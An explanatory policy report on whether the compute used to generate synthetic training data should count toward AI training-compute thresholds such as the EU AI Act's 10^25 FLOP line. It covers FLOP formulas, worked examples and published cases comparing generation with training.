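# Should the compute used to generate synthetic training data count toward AI training thresholds?

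## What is training compute, and how does one model's output become another's training data?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training an AI model. Under several laws and proposals, a developer whose model exceeds a set number of operations takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing for dangerous abilities. Counting the operations was fairly simple when models learned from human-written text. Much training text is now generated by other models, which also takes computation, and rules differ on whether to include that computation in the total. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act include it when the data is private. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an expert study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended leaving most of it out.

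Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Math*, gave about 347,000 problems from maths forums to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and kept 7.5 million of its worked solutions, a few of them as long as a short novel. They then trained two smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on these solutions. With a Python interpreter and a majority vote over 16 attempts at each question, both models got every answer right on the 2024 and 2025 papers of the AIME, a hard American school maths competition. If the developer of such a model had to report how much compute it took, the total would plainly include the smaller model's training. It is less clear whether the total should also include the compute used to generate the solutions, which that training depended on.

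### Operations, passes and updates

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running an input through the model once to produce an output is called a forward pass. A language model generates an essay one token at a time, with a forward pass for each.

During training, the software also compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly. This is called a gradient update. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass alone (roughly 6 operations per parameter against 2), so generating a token takes less compute than training another model of the same size on it.

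Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that AI chips handle. FLOP measures the total number of operations, but people often confuse it with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. This paper predates the Joint Research Centre study, which has the same main title and shares an author.

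Only the parameters active on each token count toward training compute. Many large models process each token with only a few of their many sub-networks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion on each token, so its compute is calculated from the 55 billion.

### Why regulators chose compute

Erben and colleagues list four advantages of basing thresholds on training compute. First, compute roughly tracks capability. Across hundreds of language models, those with larger training runs predict text better, and better prediction has tended to bring broader abilities. Second, a developer can estimate the figure before training and knows it before release, whereas a test of dangerous abilities needs a finished model. Third, outsiders can check it to some degree, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer ran, and for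 how long, without seeing the model. Fourth, compute tracks cost, so a threshold keeps the burden on companies that can afford it.

Of these, the link to capability has weakened most. Models can now perform better by computing for longer when they answer a question, and training compute totals don't include that computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", but still finds a consensus that thresholds are useful as a pre-screen. Defenders of thresholds originally had a similar role in mind. Heim and Koessler proposed compute as an "initial filter" to select models for closer examination, which would then determine what the developer must do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise says that lawmakers rely on training compute mainly because it makes models of concern easy to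 identify in advance.

The AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as a reporting threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model passes it must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft. The developer may argue in the notification that the model is not among the most advanced despite its compute, and the extra duties end if the Commission agrees. The Commission has been able to fine developers who breach these duties since 2 August 2026.

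A compute cap is stricter than a reporting threshold because it forbids training above the line. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments might restrain AI development, gives two conditions for training thresholds to work as caps: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and the models that developers can train below the line must not be dangerous. Overcounting compute under a reporting threshold means some paperwork for the developer and perhaps an argument with the regulator, but under a cap it stops the training run.

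### Four ways that models write training data

The researcher Nathan Lambert defines synthetic data as any training data that another AI model at least partly generated, a definition he calls very broad (*Lecture 7* of a course on training methods). The model that produces the data is called the teacher and the model that trains on it is called the student, although one model can be both. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. Strictly, distillation means training the student to match the teacher's probabilities over every possible next token, but most people now also use the word for training on the teacher's text.

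Synthetic data can enter as early as pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. Developers have a teacher model rewrite existing documents in a cleaner or more instructive form, or compose new ones from a seed. NVIDIA did both for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. To make one set of quiz questions, its researchers extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles and had a Qwen model turn each statement, with its surrounding text, into a question. A larger Qwen model wrote 5.4 million summaries of court cases. Web text, partly filtered and partly synthetic, made up about 49 per cent of the tokens in the first phase of pre-training and 38 per cent in the second.

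The model that generates the training data is usually different from the model that learns from it. The research group Epoch AI gives the example of Microsoft's phi-4, which learned from text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Because the output is ordinary text, any other model can train on it. NVIDIA first tested its legal datasets on a much smaller model, where they raised the average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. It then used the datasets to train the large model and published them.

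Developers use reasoning traces later, at the fine-tuning stage, to train an already capable model on a narrower set of examples. The maths dataset above is one example. The developer collects problems, the teacher writes out its intermediate steps and an answer to each, a checker usually removes solutions with wrong answers, and the student learns to predict the remaining solutions token by token. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) explains that this method is appealing because a smaller model can learn to reason well without reinforcement learning of its own. In *Learning to Reason* (2025), solutions by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 15,500 tokens, 4.4 times the length of gpt-oss-120b's solutions to the same problems, so the choice of teacher alone can change the amount of text generated severalfold.

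The teacher is typically the larger model, and its traces are easy to reuse. *OpenThoughts* (2025) describes a public collection of 1.2 million examples, with a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. *Compress-Distill* (2026) used traces from two teachers to train four students from three model families. Distillation in the strict sense, which matches probabilities token by token, is harder to use across models. Lambert points out that it requires the teacher and student to divide text into tokens in the same way, which mostly confines it to a single company's family of models.

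Search uses computation to make many attempts and keep a few. The simplest form is rejection sampling, which means generating a batch of candidates, scoring them, and training on the best. For programs that run on graphics chips, the *Nemotron 3 Ultra* pipeline had teachers write several versions of each program, rejected those that failed to compile or gave wrong results, and kept the fastest of the rest. For the maths dataset, Du and colleagues had the teacher attempt each problem eight times in each of six settings (three levels of effort, with and without Python). The 347,000 problems in the final set therefore took about 16.7 million attempts, of which 7.5 million were kept. The teacher made at least another 7.7 million attempts at problems that the researchers then dropped as too easy.

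A more elaborate form of search explores branches. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system, learned entirely from games against itself. At each position, its network suggested moves and a search procedure played out many possible continuations to find better ones. The network then trained on the improved choices, so its next suggestions were better. The same model was both teacher and student, and the search made the teacher more skilled. Some search data, such as a fast, correct program, is useful to any model. Erben and colleagues judge that AlphaGo Zero's positions would lose much of their value for a different model, because they suited the state of that one network when it played them, but they did not test this.

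The last route is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Each attempt by an agent, a model that acts through tools, is called a rollout. Given a task such as fixing a bug in a program, the agent reads files, runs commands and responds to the results until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. A checker scores the result, for instance by running hidden tests on the repaired program, and a gradient update makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely. The updated model then produces the next batch. In the main reinforcement learning stage of *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the model made 16 rollouts per prompt, each limited to 48,000 tokens at first and 64,000 later. The specialist model for software repair could take up to 200 turns per task.

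In reinforcement learning, the student generates its own training data, which quickly goes out of date. Even within one training run, a rollout may come from a version of the model a few updates old, and the training software has to correct for the mismatch. However, a recorded rollout that suits only one model for reinforcement learning can serve as a fine-tuning example for many. NVIDIA used about 21,700 web-research rollouts from OpenResearcher, a public collection that another group had made with gpt-oss-120b, without regenerating them. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's recorded sessions completed 41.5 per cent of tasks on WebArena, a test of website use, and 33.6 per cent when the researchers removed the teacher's reasoning from those sessions.

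Some current methods make the distinction between teacher and student even less clear. In the final stage of training NVIDIA's model, the student generated the rollouts and more than ten specialist teachers scored them token by token. Several of those teachers were derived from the student. Lambert describes a variant that uses only one model. The teacher is the student with a hint added to its input, and the student learns to work without the hint.

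### Three costs

Epoch AI divides the computation behind a distilled model into three parts: training the teacher, running the teacher to produce the data (generation compute), and training the student. The same division fits synthetic data in general. Within the student's training, the passes that directly change its parameters make up the update compute. When a model learns from its own output, the first and third parts are the same computation, while generation remains separate. When several students train on the same dataset, they share the same generation compute.

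In the maths example, different organisations carried out the three steps. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b. Du and colleagues at NVIDIA ran it for about 24 million attempts. Alibaba had already pre-trained the students, and the NVIDIA team fine-tuned them. The dataset is now public, so the next developer to use it will only have to train a student.

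## How is the compute spent on generating data calculated?

For a language model, update compute and generation compute are both a number of parameters multiplied by a number of tokens and by a constant, 6 for updates and 2 for generation. The 2 arises because the chips multiply each active parameter by a number from the previous layer and add the result to a running total. Training needs two more such calculations, one to adjust the parameter and one to carry the error back a layer, which brings the total to 6. Erben and colleagues use the same figures, which give two formulas:

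Update compute ≈ 6 × student parameters × training tokens

Generation compute ≈ 2 × teacher parameters × tokens processed

The second formula includes the samples that the developer discarded, because generating them also used compute. It leaves out the compute used to train the teacher; whether to count that is a separate question.

To compare the two costs for the same data, let k be the number of tokens the teacher generates for each token the developer keeps, and e the number of times the student trains on the kept data. For each kept token, the teacher performs 2k operations per parameter and the student 6e. Dividing one by the other gives:

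Generation ÷ updates ≈ (teacher size ÷ student size) × k ÷ 3e

If a model trains once on its own output and the developer keeps all of it, generating the data takes a third as much compute as the training updates. Generation takes more compute than the updates when the size ratio (generating model to trained model), multiplied by k (tokens generated per token kept) and divided by e (training passes over the data), exceeds 3.

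Generating a dataset can take more compute than training one model on it but less than training another. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For part of the coding data, the team had a 32-billion-parameter teacher write up to 16 answers to each problem and kept the ones that passed tests. It then trained a 7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter student on the data for two passes each. Generation would take more compute than training the larger student on this data only if the teacher wrote more than 6 tokens for each one kept. For the smaller student, the teacher would need to write more than 1.3.

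### A worked example

Suppose a student model with 30 billion active parameters trains once on 15 trillion tokens, and a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters wrote 2 trillion of them. Updating the student's weights takes 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion, or 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the developer kept everything the teacher wrote, generation took 2 × 200 billion × 2 trillion, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer kept one sample in ten, the teacher had to write 20 trillion tokens, which took 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

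| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 2.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Updates and generation, every sample kept | 3.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Updates and generation, one sample in ten kept | 1.07 × 10^25 | Yes |

The teacher generated only 13 per cent of the student's training tokens. When one sample in ten is kept, producing that 13 per cent takes about three times as much compute as the student's entire training. Generating the synthetic tokens takes 22 times as much compute as training the student on them.

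The result is also quite sensitive to k. A developer who kept one sample in nine would be at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines give an example in which a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10. The compute for all 100 counts if the data is private.

### Tokens that the model reads

Tokens that the teacher reads also need a forward pass, so the count should include prompts, documents and the results of tool calls. For agents, these can make up most of the count. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on simulated customer-service tasks. The model processed 2.49 billion tokens during its rollouts and trained on 108 million, so k is about 23 if it includes tokens read. Because teacher and student are the same model, the formula puts the compute for generation at 7.7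 times that for the updates. This agrees with the paper's report that generation took 89 per cent of total compute.

Selection explains only part of that factor of 23. The model attempted each task 16 times, and the researchers dropped any task on which all 16 attempts earned the same reward. They kept at least 8 of the 20 tasks in each batch, so selection accounts for a factor of at most 2.5. The rest is probably because an agent's whole conversation goes back into the model at every turn, and a simple count of input tokens includes it each time.

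In practice the chips can skip much of this work, because serving software keeps a key-value cache, which stores the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that in one day of the Chinese company DeepSeek's public service, the models took in 608 billion tokens, of which 342 billion came from the cache, and wrote 168 billion. Counting every token gives 776 billion, but only 434 billion needed fresh computation.

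The compute needed to generate the same data depends on how the system handles caching. When Reflection AI trained its open model Beam, it kept each rollout on the same chips between tool calls so that the cache remained usable (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The system in *TAILROLL* (2026) can move unfinished rollouts between chips and rebuild the cache by running the text through the model again, which adds FLOP without adding any data. An accurate count therefore requires the serving logs as well as the finished dataset.

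### Long rollouts

The constants 2 and 6 leave out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute for tokens that come later in a text. The omission makes little difference for ordinary pre-training. Reflection AI puts attention at about 2 per cent of Beam's pre-training compute. Erben and colleagues found that the simple formula came within about 6 per cent of a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens.

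The simple formula undercounts the compute for long rollouts because it leaves out attention. *RSIMed* (2026), a paper on training medical models, counts the compute for attention at each token as 4 × layers × width × the token's position, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. A conventional dense model has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, so averaged over a whole text, attention uses as much compute as everything else once the text's length in tokens reaches 12 times the width. For a width of 8,192, this happens at about 98,000 tokens, where the simple formula would miss half of the compute. Models with forms of attention that use less compute reach that point later. But agent rollouts are often between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens long, according to Gill and colleagues, so the gap matters in practice.

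A footnote in the European Commission's guidelines lets developers ignore the compute spent on attention if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. This seems to be a slip, because *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 paper behind the formula, applies the one-twelfth rule to the model's width. Practically every language model would pass the test as printed, however long its rollouts.

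### Mixture-of-experts models

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks at a time, counting the wrong parameters can put the estimate on the wrong side of a threshold. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active on each token, and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters and 7.2 × 10^25 with total parameters, which is more than seven times the EU threshold. The guidelines' formula uses total parameters, but it applies only to dense models, which use every parameter on every token.

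It isn't always obvious which parameters to count. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained several of Google's Gemma models, the smaller of which have both an "effective" and a total parameter count. A training step of the largest model took 13.3 times as much compute as a step of the smallest when counting effective parameters, and 6.0 times as much when counting total parameters. The paper gives both ratios because the true ratio lies somewhere between them.

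### Graders and undisclosed teachers

The ratio formula also leaves out the compute used to choose which samples to keep. This can be close to zero, as in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), where computing the rewards took 0.003 hours over 150 steps of reinforcement learning. But if the grader is a large model, grading can take more compute than generation. *RLPE* (2026), which trained a model to write prompts, used five chips in each run: two for training, one for generating rollouts and two for the grading model. A full count should therefore add 2 × grader parameters × the tokens that the grader reads and writes. Developers sometimes leave this out. For example, the chip-hours in *RSIMed* cover only the training machine, although the models that proposed and judged the tasks ran on a separate server.

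The compute is harder to calculate when the teacher's size is undisclosed, because the student's developer can count the tokens but doesn't know the parameter count to multiply them by. Gill and colleagues faced a small version of this problem when they used a commercial OpenAI model of undisclosed size to decide which rollouts to stop early. They calculated the result twice, once as if that model used no compute and once as if it were as large as the model in training. The result changed by at most 2.3 percentage points, because the OpenAI model processed few tokens.

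For a teacher that generates trillions of tokens, the same approach gives a range too wide to be useful. Suppose the developer in the worked example knows only that the teacher has between 50 billion and 500 billion active parameters. With one sample in ten kept, the total is between 4.7 × 10^24 and 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold falls inside that range, so only the teacher's owner could determine whether the total exceeds it.

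### Counting chips instead of tokens

All of this starts from the model's architecture. The European Commission's guidelines also let developers start from the hardware:

Compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that is actually used. In one of the guidelines' examples, a developer trained a model for 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, this comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

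Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models for which both were possible, and the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They mainly recommend the hardware method because it is simple, works for any training technique, and reveals less about a company's methods. It covers whatever ran on the chips, including the failed samples, graders and long contexts that a count of tokens can miss.

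The study acknowledges two drawbacks of the method for synthetic data, though. If several kinds of work share the same chips, the total does not show how much compute went to each. This complicates applying the EU's rule, which treats private and public data differently. The method also doesn't work for chips that the developer cannot observe, such as those running another company's model.

Another weakness of the hardware method is that its result depends on the utilisation figure. Beam's pre-training ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, each with a peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second. At the 50 per cent utilisation that the guidelines assume in their examples, the hardware method gives 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to cross the threshold. The architecture method gives 3.3 × 10^24, about a quarter as much. Reflection AI reports that utilisation actually averaged 18 per cent, and that only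 77 per cent of the time went into steps that ended up in the final model. With those figures, the hardware method gives 3.6 × 10^24.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Reflection AI calculated its utilisation from the 6-operations formula. The hardware method is an independent check only if the utilisation figure doesn't come from that formula. The gap between 18 and 50 per cent is also far wider than the 30 per cent margin of error the Commission allows.

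### Why generation takes so many chip-hours

Utilisation is usually lower still when a model generates text. In training, the whole text already exists, so the chips can process its tokens in parallel. During generation, the model must produce each token before it can start on the next. For every token, the chips fetch the parameters from memory and perform only two operations with each, and fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. *SortedRL* (2026) and *History Rhymes* (2025) both identify this memory traffic as the main limit on the speed of rollouts.

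Engineers partly solve this by generating many texts at once, so that one fetch of the model's parameters serves all of them. But each text has its own cache, which takes up memory and also has to travel to the processor. In a mixture-of-experts model, different texts also need different sub-networks. DeepSeek V3 computes with 37 billion parameters per token, but Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that a large batch may need nearly all 671 billion from memory. Reading and writing a token take about the same number of operations, yet even a carefully tuned system writes more slowly than it reads. In SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a machine with eight H100s read 52,300 tokens a second and wrote 22,300.

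Uneven answer lengths waste more time. If training cannot start until the last rollout is finished, most of the chips wait for a few very long answers. In the runs that *BatchGen* (2026) traced, these last answers took between 30 and 80 per cent of the rollout time. *History Rhymes* reports one step in which the first chip to finish was idle for about 76 per cent of the step.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the chip-hours for each stage of Olmo 3's development, which can be compared with FLOP. In the reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generating rollouts took 68,500 chip-hours and training on them took 27,400, so generation took 71 per cent of the combined chip-hours. Training processed 18.7 billion tokens, so the updates took about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. If the model had trained on every token it generated, generation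 would have taken a third as many FLOP as the updates, or 25 per cent of the combined FLOP.

Generation's true share of FLOP was somewhat higher, because the Olmo team discarded groups of answers that all earned the same reward. But the model would have had to generate 7.5 tokens for each one it trained on for generation's share of FLOP to match its share of chip-hours. The training chips were also idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts. Without that idle time, generation's share of chip-hours would have been above 90 per cent.

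At 50 per cent utilisation, the hardware formula would give 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP for those 68,500 hours. With no discarded tokens, the architecture formula gives about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, a hundred times less. Even if the model had discarded four out of five tokens, the hardware estimate would be 20 times too high.

Chip-hours also depend on how a developer divides up the machines. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, Morrison and colleagues list 2,853 chip-hours each for generation and training, yet generation used 4.7 times as much energy. Papers on reinforcement learning usually report generation's share of running time, and the results vary widely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) reports 49 to 58 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model, while *History Rhymes* reports over 95 per cent when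 answers could run to 32,000 tokens or more. A regulator would need the token counts or the utilisation for both generation and training before comparing such a figure with a FLOP threshold.

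## How large is generation compared with the training it feeds?

Generating synthetic data can take hundreds of times as much compute as the training it feeds, or a tiny fraction as much. Few developers publish both amounts, so for most models the ratio has to be estimated from token counts and model sizes, some of which are guesses.

### From AlphaGo Zero to Tülu

AlphaGo Zero, the Go system that learned from games against itself, is at the high extreme. According to Erben and colleagues, its search used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on that move used about 10^11. Generation therefore used about 540 times as much compute as training. Since a forward pass takes a third as much compute as a training step, the search must have run the network roughly 1,600 times to choose each move, which provided one training example.

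Tülu 405B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, is near the other extreme. Late in training, it learned from pairs of answers to prefer the more useful one. The answers came from a pool of outside models and Tülu itself, and another capable model graded them. Erben and colleagues put this step at about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the base model took roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 80,000 times as much.

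However, the 5 × 10^20 FLOP covers only the updates and one pass over the answers by a frozen copy of the model. It leaves out writing and grading the answers, which make up most of the generation, but including them would hardly matter. The updates used about 150 million tokens. If a model of the same size had written ten tokens for each one used, the writing would have taken 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.003 per cent of the base model's training compute.

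That would still be more than three times the compute of the updates in the preference step. Generation can thus use more compute than the updates it feeds and still be a negligible share of the model's total. For a legal threshold, the relevant comparison is with the total.

### Synthetic text in pre-training

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model. It called this a "relatively extreme" case because phi-4 was trained on an unusually large share of synthetic text. The estimate is rough because the data came from GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed.

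Some pre-training sets now contain trillions of synthetic tokens. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe an open model with 13 billion active parameters that trained on 17 trillion tokens. For its training data, the company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion were rewritten web pages. The model's updates took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute for generation depends on how large the rewriting model was:

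| Active parameters of the rewriting model | Compute to write 8 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Compared with Trinity Large's pre-training updates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 4.8 × 10^22 | 4% |
| 30 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 36% |
| 100 billion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 121% |

Reading the original pages would roughly double these figures if the originals were as long as the new versions.

The top row is probably closest to the truth. DatologyAI built on the method in *BeyondWeb* (2025), which contrasts having a large model compose text from scratch with having a small model rephrase existing pages using less compute. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on fully synthetic training data, notes that BeyondWeb found diminishing returns from rephrasers larger than about 3 billion parameters. A developer can therefore use a few per cent of the training compute to generate half as many tokens as its model trains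 on.

Reasoning data involves fewer tokens but usually larger teachers. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) that has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 23 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. After pre-training, the model was trained on a reported 500 billion tokens of maths, science and coding problems with solutions written by a reasoning model. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters would need 10^23 FLOP to write that many tokens, which is 1 per cent of the EU's threshold and about 2 per cent of GLM-4.5's own training. If the teacher wrote four tokens for every one kept, generation would still take only 4 per cent of the threshold.

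*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar stage for a Korean and English model, but its figures conflict. It puts synthetic data at about 80 per cent of the stage's 1.15 trillion tokens, or 920 billion, but also says that only about half of the 850 billion reasoning tokens were synthetic. Even if all the remaining tokens were synthetic, the overall share would be at most 63 per cent. For 425 to 920 billion synthetic tokens, the same 100-billion-parameter teacher would need 0.9 to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting discarded output.

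### Small students and large teachers

Generating data easily takes more compute than training on it when the student model is very small. For *It's All Training*, the French company PleIAs built SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens based mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Producing the final dataset took 6,145 chip-hours, while pre-training a 600-million-parameter model on it took 843. PleIAs trained four models on the data, but even if the generation is divided equally among them, each model's share is 1,536 chip-hours, or 1.8 times the pre-training of the 600-million-parameter model.

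The gap is probably narrower in FLOP. The model that wrote SYNTH's questions had 12 billion parameters. If a model of that size wrote the whole dataset, generation took about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3.4 times as much as the student's updates. PleIAs estimates 4.4 × 10^21, but it assumes the chips ran at 20 per cent of peak speed, which is high for generation. By either estimate, the total is less than a thousandth of the EU threshold.

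Generation's share of total compute tends to fall as the student model grows. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports the chip-hours used by a method that trains a generator to rewrite scarce human text. Training and running the generator took 26.7 per cent of all chip-hours for a 400-million-parameter student and 19.2 per cent for a 1.1-billion-parameter student, even though the larger student's dataset started from nearly three times as much human text.

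Distillation in the strict sense, where the student matches the teacher's probabilities, can keep the ratio high for larger students as well. Meta pre-trained *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) this way. The method discards no samples, but the teacher normally has to run a forward pass on every token the student trains on, not just the synthetic ones. If the teacher has ten times as many active parameters as the student, its passes take 3.3 times as much compute as the student's updates.

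Developers can avoid much of this computation. Epoch AI notes that Meta "codistilled" Llama 4 Maverick from a larger model, Behemoth, meaning that the two trained together. The passes the teacher runs for its own training can then also supply probabilities for the student. A developer can also store the probabilities and reuse them for several students.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generation takes a quarter of the total FLOP if the model trains once on every token it generates. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts compute this way for several published methods. One of them, LUFFY, combines seven of the model's own attempts at each question with one existing solution from a stronger model. Its generation share is lower, at about 21 per cent, because the count excludes the compute used to generate the existing solution.

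The figure for the customer-service agent that Gill and colleagues trained is far higher, at 89 per cent, partly because it counts text that the model reread at each turn. Most other reports give only how the developer divided its chips or time.

How developers divide their chips at least shows how much hardware they set aside for generation. The table compares Olmo 3 and Beam with two smaller runs, from *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *FlashNext-RL* (2026).

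| Reinforcement learning run | Hardware for updates | Hardware for generation | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instella-MoE | 8 chips | 16 chips | 67% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 8 machines | 20 machines | 71% |
| FlashNext-RL | 8 chips | 24 chips | 75% |
| Beam | up to 1,920 chips | up to 8,576 chips | 82% |

The hardware assigned to updates may also be idle for much of the run. *Olmo 3* estimates that generation used about 5 times as much chip time as training, excluding idle time, and about 14 times as much in another run. The first figure looks low because, with the training machines idle three quarters of the time, the ratio would be 10.

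Generation takes a larger share of the time when answers are longer. In the short first stage of reinforcement learning for *CantoneseLLM v2*, generation took 37 per cent of the time for an 8-billion-parameter model and 23 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter one. In the second stage, when the reasoning traces grew longer, it took 81 and 87 per cent. Gholipour et al. cite earlier measurements of roughly 70, 85 and over 90 per cent, the highest for long outputs. All these figures are shares of time, not of FLOP.

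Generation's contribution to a model's total compute is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used one fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. If generation made up between 25 and 89 per cent of the reinforcement learning compute, it was equivalent to between 5 and 18 per cent of the pre-training compute.

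Beam is a more recent and much larger case. Reflection AI used about 10,500 chips for four weeks and generated more than 100 million rollouts. It believes this is one of the largest such runs by any open developer. Beam's pre-training used 6,144 chips for under four weeks, so the later run took at least 1.7 times as much chip time if all its chips ran throughout.

Generation probably took much less compute than that suggests. If the rollouts averaged 100,000 tokens, generating them took 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 14 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. The true figure could be higher, because Reflection AI's system recomputes a rollout's whole context at the next turn whenever the model has changed, and because a separate judge model reviewed many of the rollouts.

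Here too, a regulator could get a very different answer by counting chips. At 50 per cent utilisation, four weeks on 8,576 chips comes to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 50 times the token-based estimate and more than twice the EU threshold.

### What research budgets can tell us

In an Epoch AI study, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. They estimate that about $500 million of this, or 9.6 per cent, went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that published accounts when they listed on the stock exchange.

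The other 90 per cent of OpenAI's spending paid for data generation, but also for trial runs at various scales, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu don't estimate how much went to each. Their figures are also in dollars, and a dollar spent on experiments may buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run, because experiments often use chips less efficiently as a result of failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

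SYNTH is a rare project with a public breakdown of its compute, though it was tiny by comparison. Generation took 10,804 of its 16,044 chip-hours, or 67 per cent. Producing the final dataset took only 6,145 hours, so at least 4,600 hours of generation went to development. Even an exact figure for a company's generation spending would therefore overstate how much went into the data its released models learned from.

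### Is generation growing relative to updates?

Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that the compute used to train models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. It expected that reasoning training could soon take most of the compute in leading models. That growth rate could only be temporary. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1 probably used less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, so one or two more tenfold increases would have taken it past pre-training. The growth rate also covers both generating the training data and updating the model, so it doesn't show which was growing faster.

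Published cases suggest that training after pre-training has grown. Erben and colleagues make an "educated guess" that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. Reinforcement learning took about 20 per cent as much compute as pre-training for R1-Zero, and in 2026 it took more chip time than pre-training for Beam. But these cases come from three companies using different methods, and the Beam comparison is in chip time rather than compute.

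Generation's share of compute within reinforcement learning will probably rise too. Agents read large amounts of text that they don't train on, and harder tasks can mean more failed attempts for each useful one. Both raise the number of tokens processed per token trained on. Longer answers also require more attention compute, though this applies to updates as well as generation. Nobody has published a series of FLOP figures for one developer's models over several years, so the trend remains an inference from how the methods work.

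Some generation doesn't appear in any of these ratios. Epoch AI points out that the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to create training environments, including tools, tasks and marking criteria. For Beam, agents turned changes in software projects into tasks with automatic tests, and other models checked the results. Reflection AI narrowed several million candidate tasks from all its sources to nearly one million. The student model never trains on most of the text these models write, but its training depends on their output.

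Developers also have a strong incentive to reduce the compute used for generation. Gholipour et al. compare 80 methods for making rollouts more efficient. Some speed up generation without changing the number of operations much, while others reduce the number of operations, for example by skipping questions the model is unlikely to learn from or by ending an attempt early. When generation takes most of the compute, as it did for Gill and colleagues, reducing it by stopping attempts early lowers the total by almost the same percentage. In pre-training, using small models to rephrase text and reusing public datasets also keep generation compute down.

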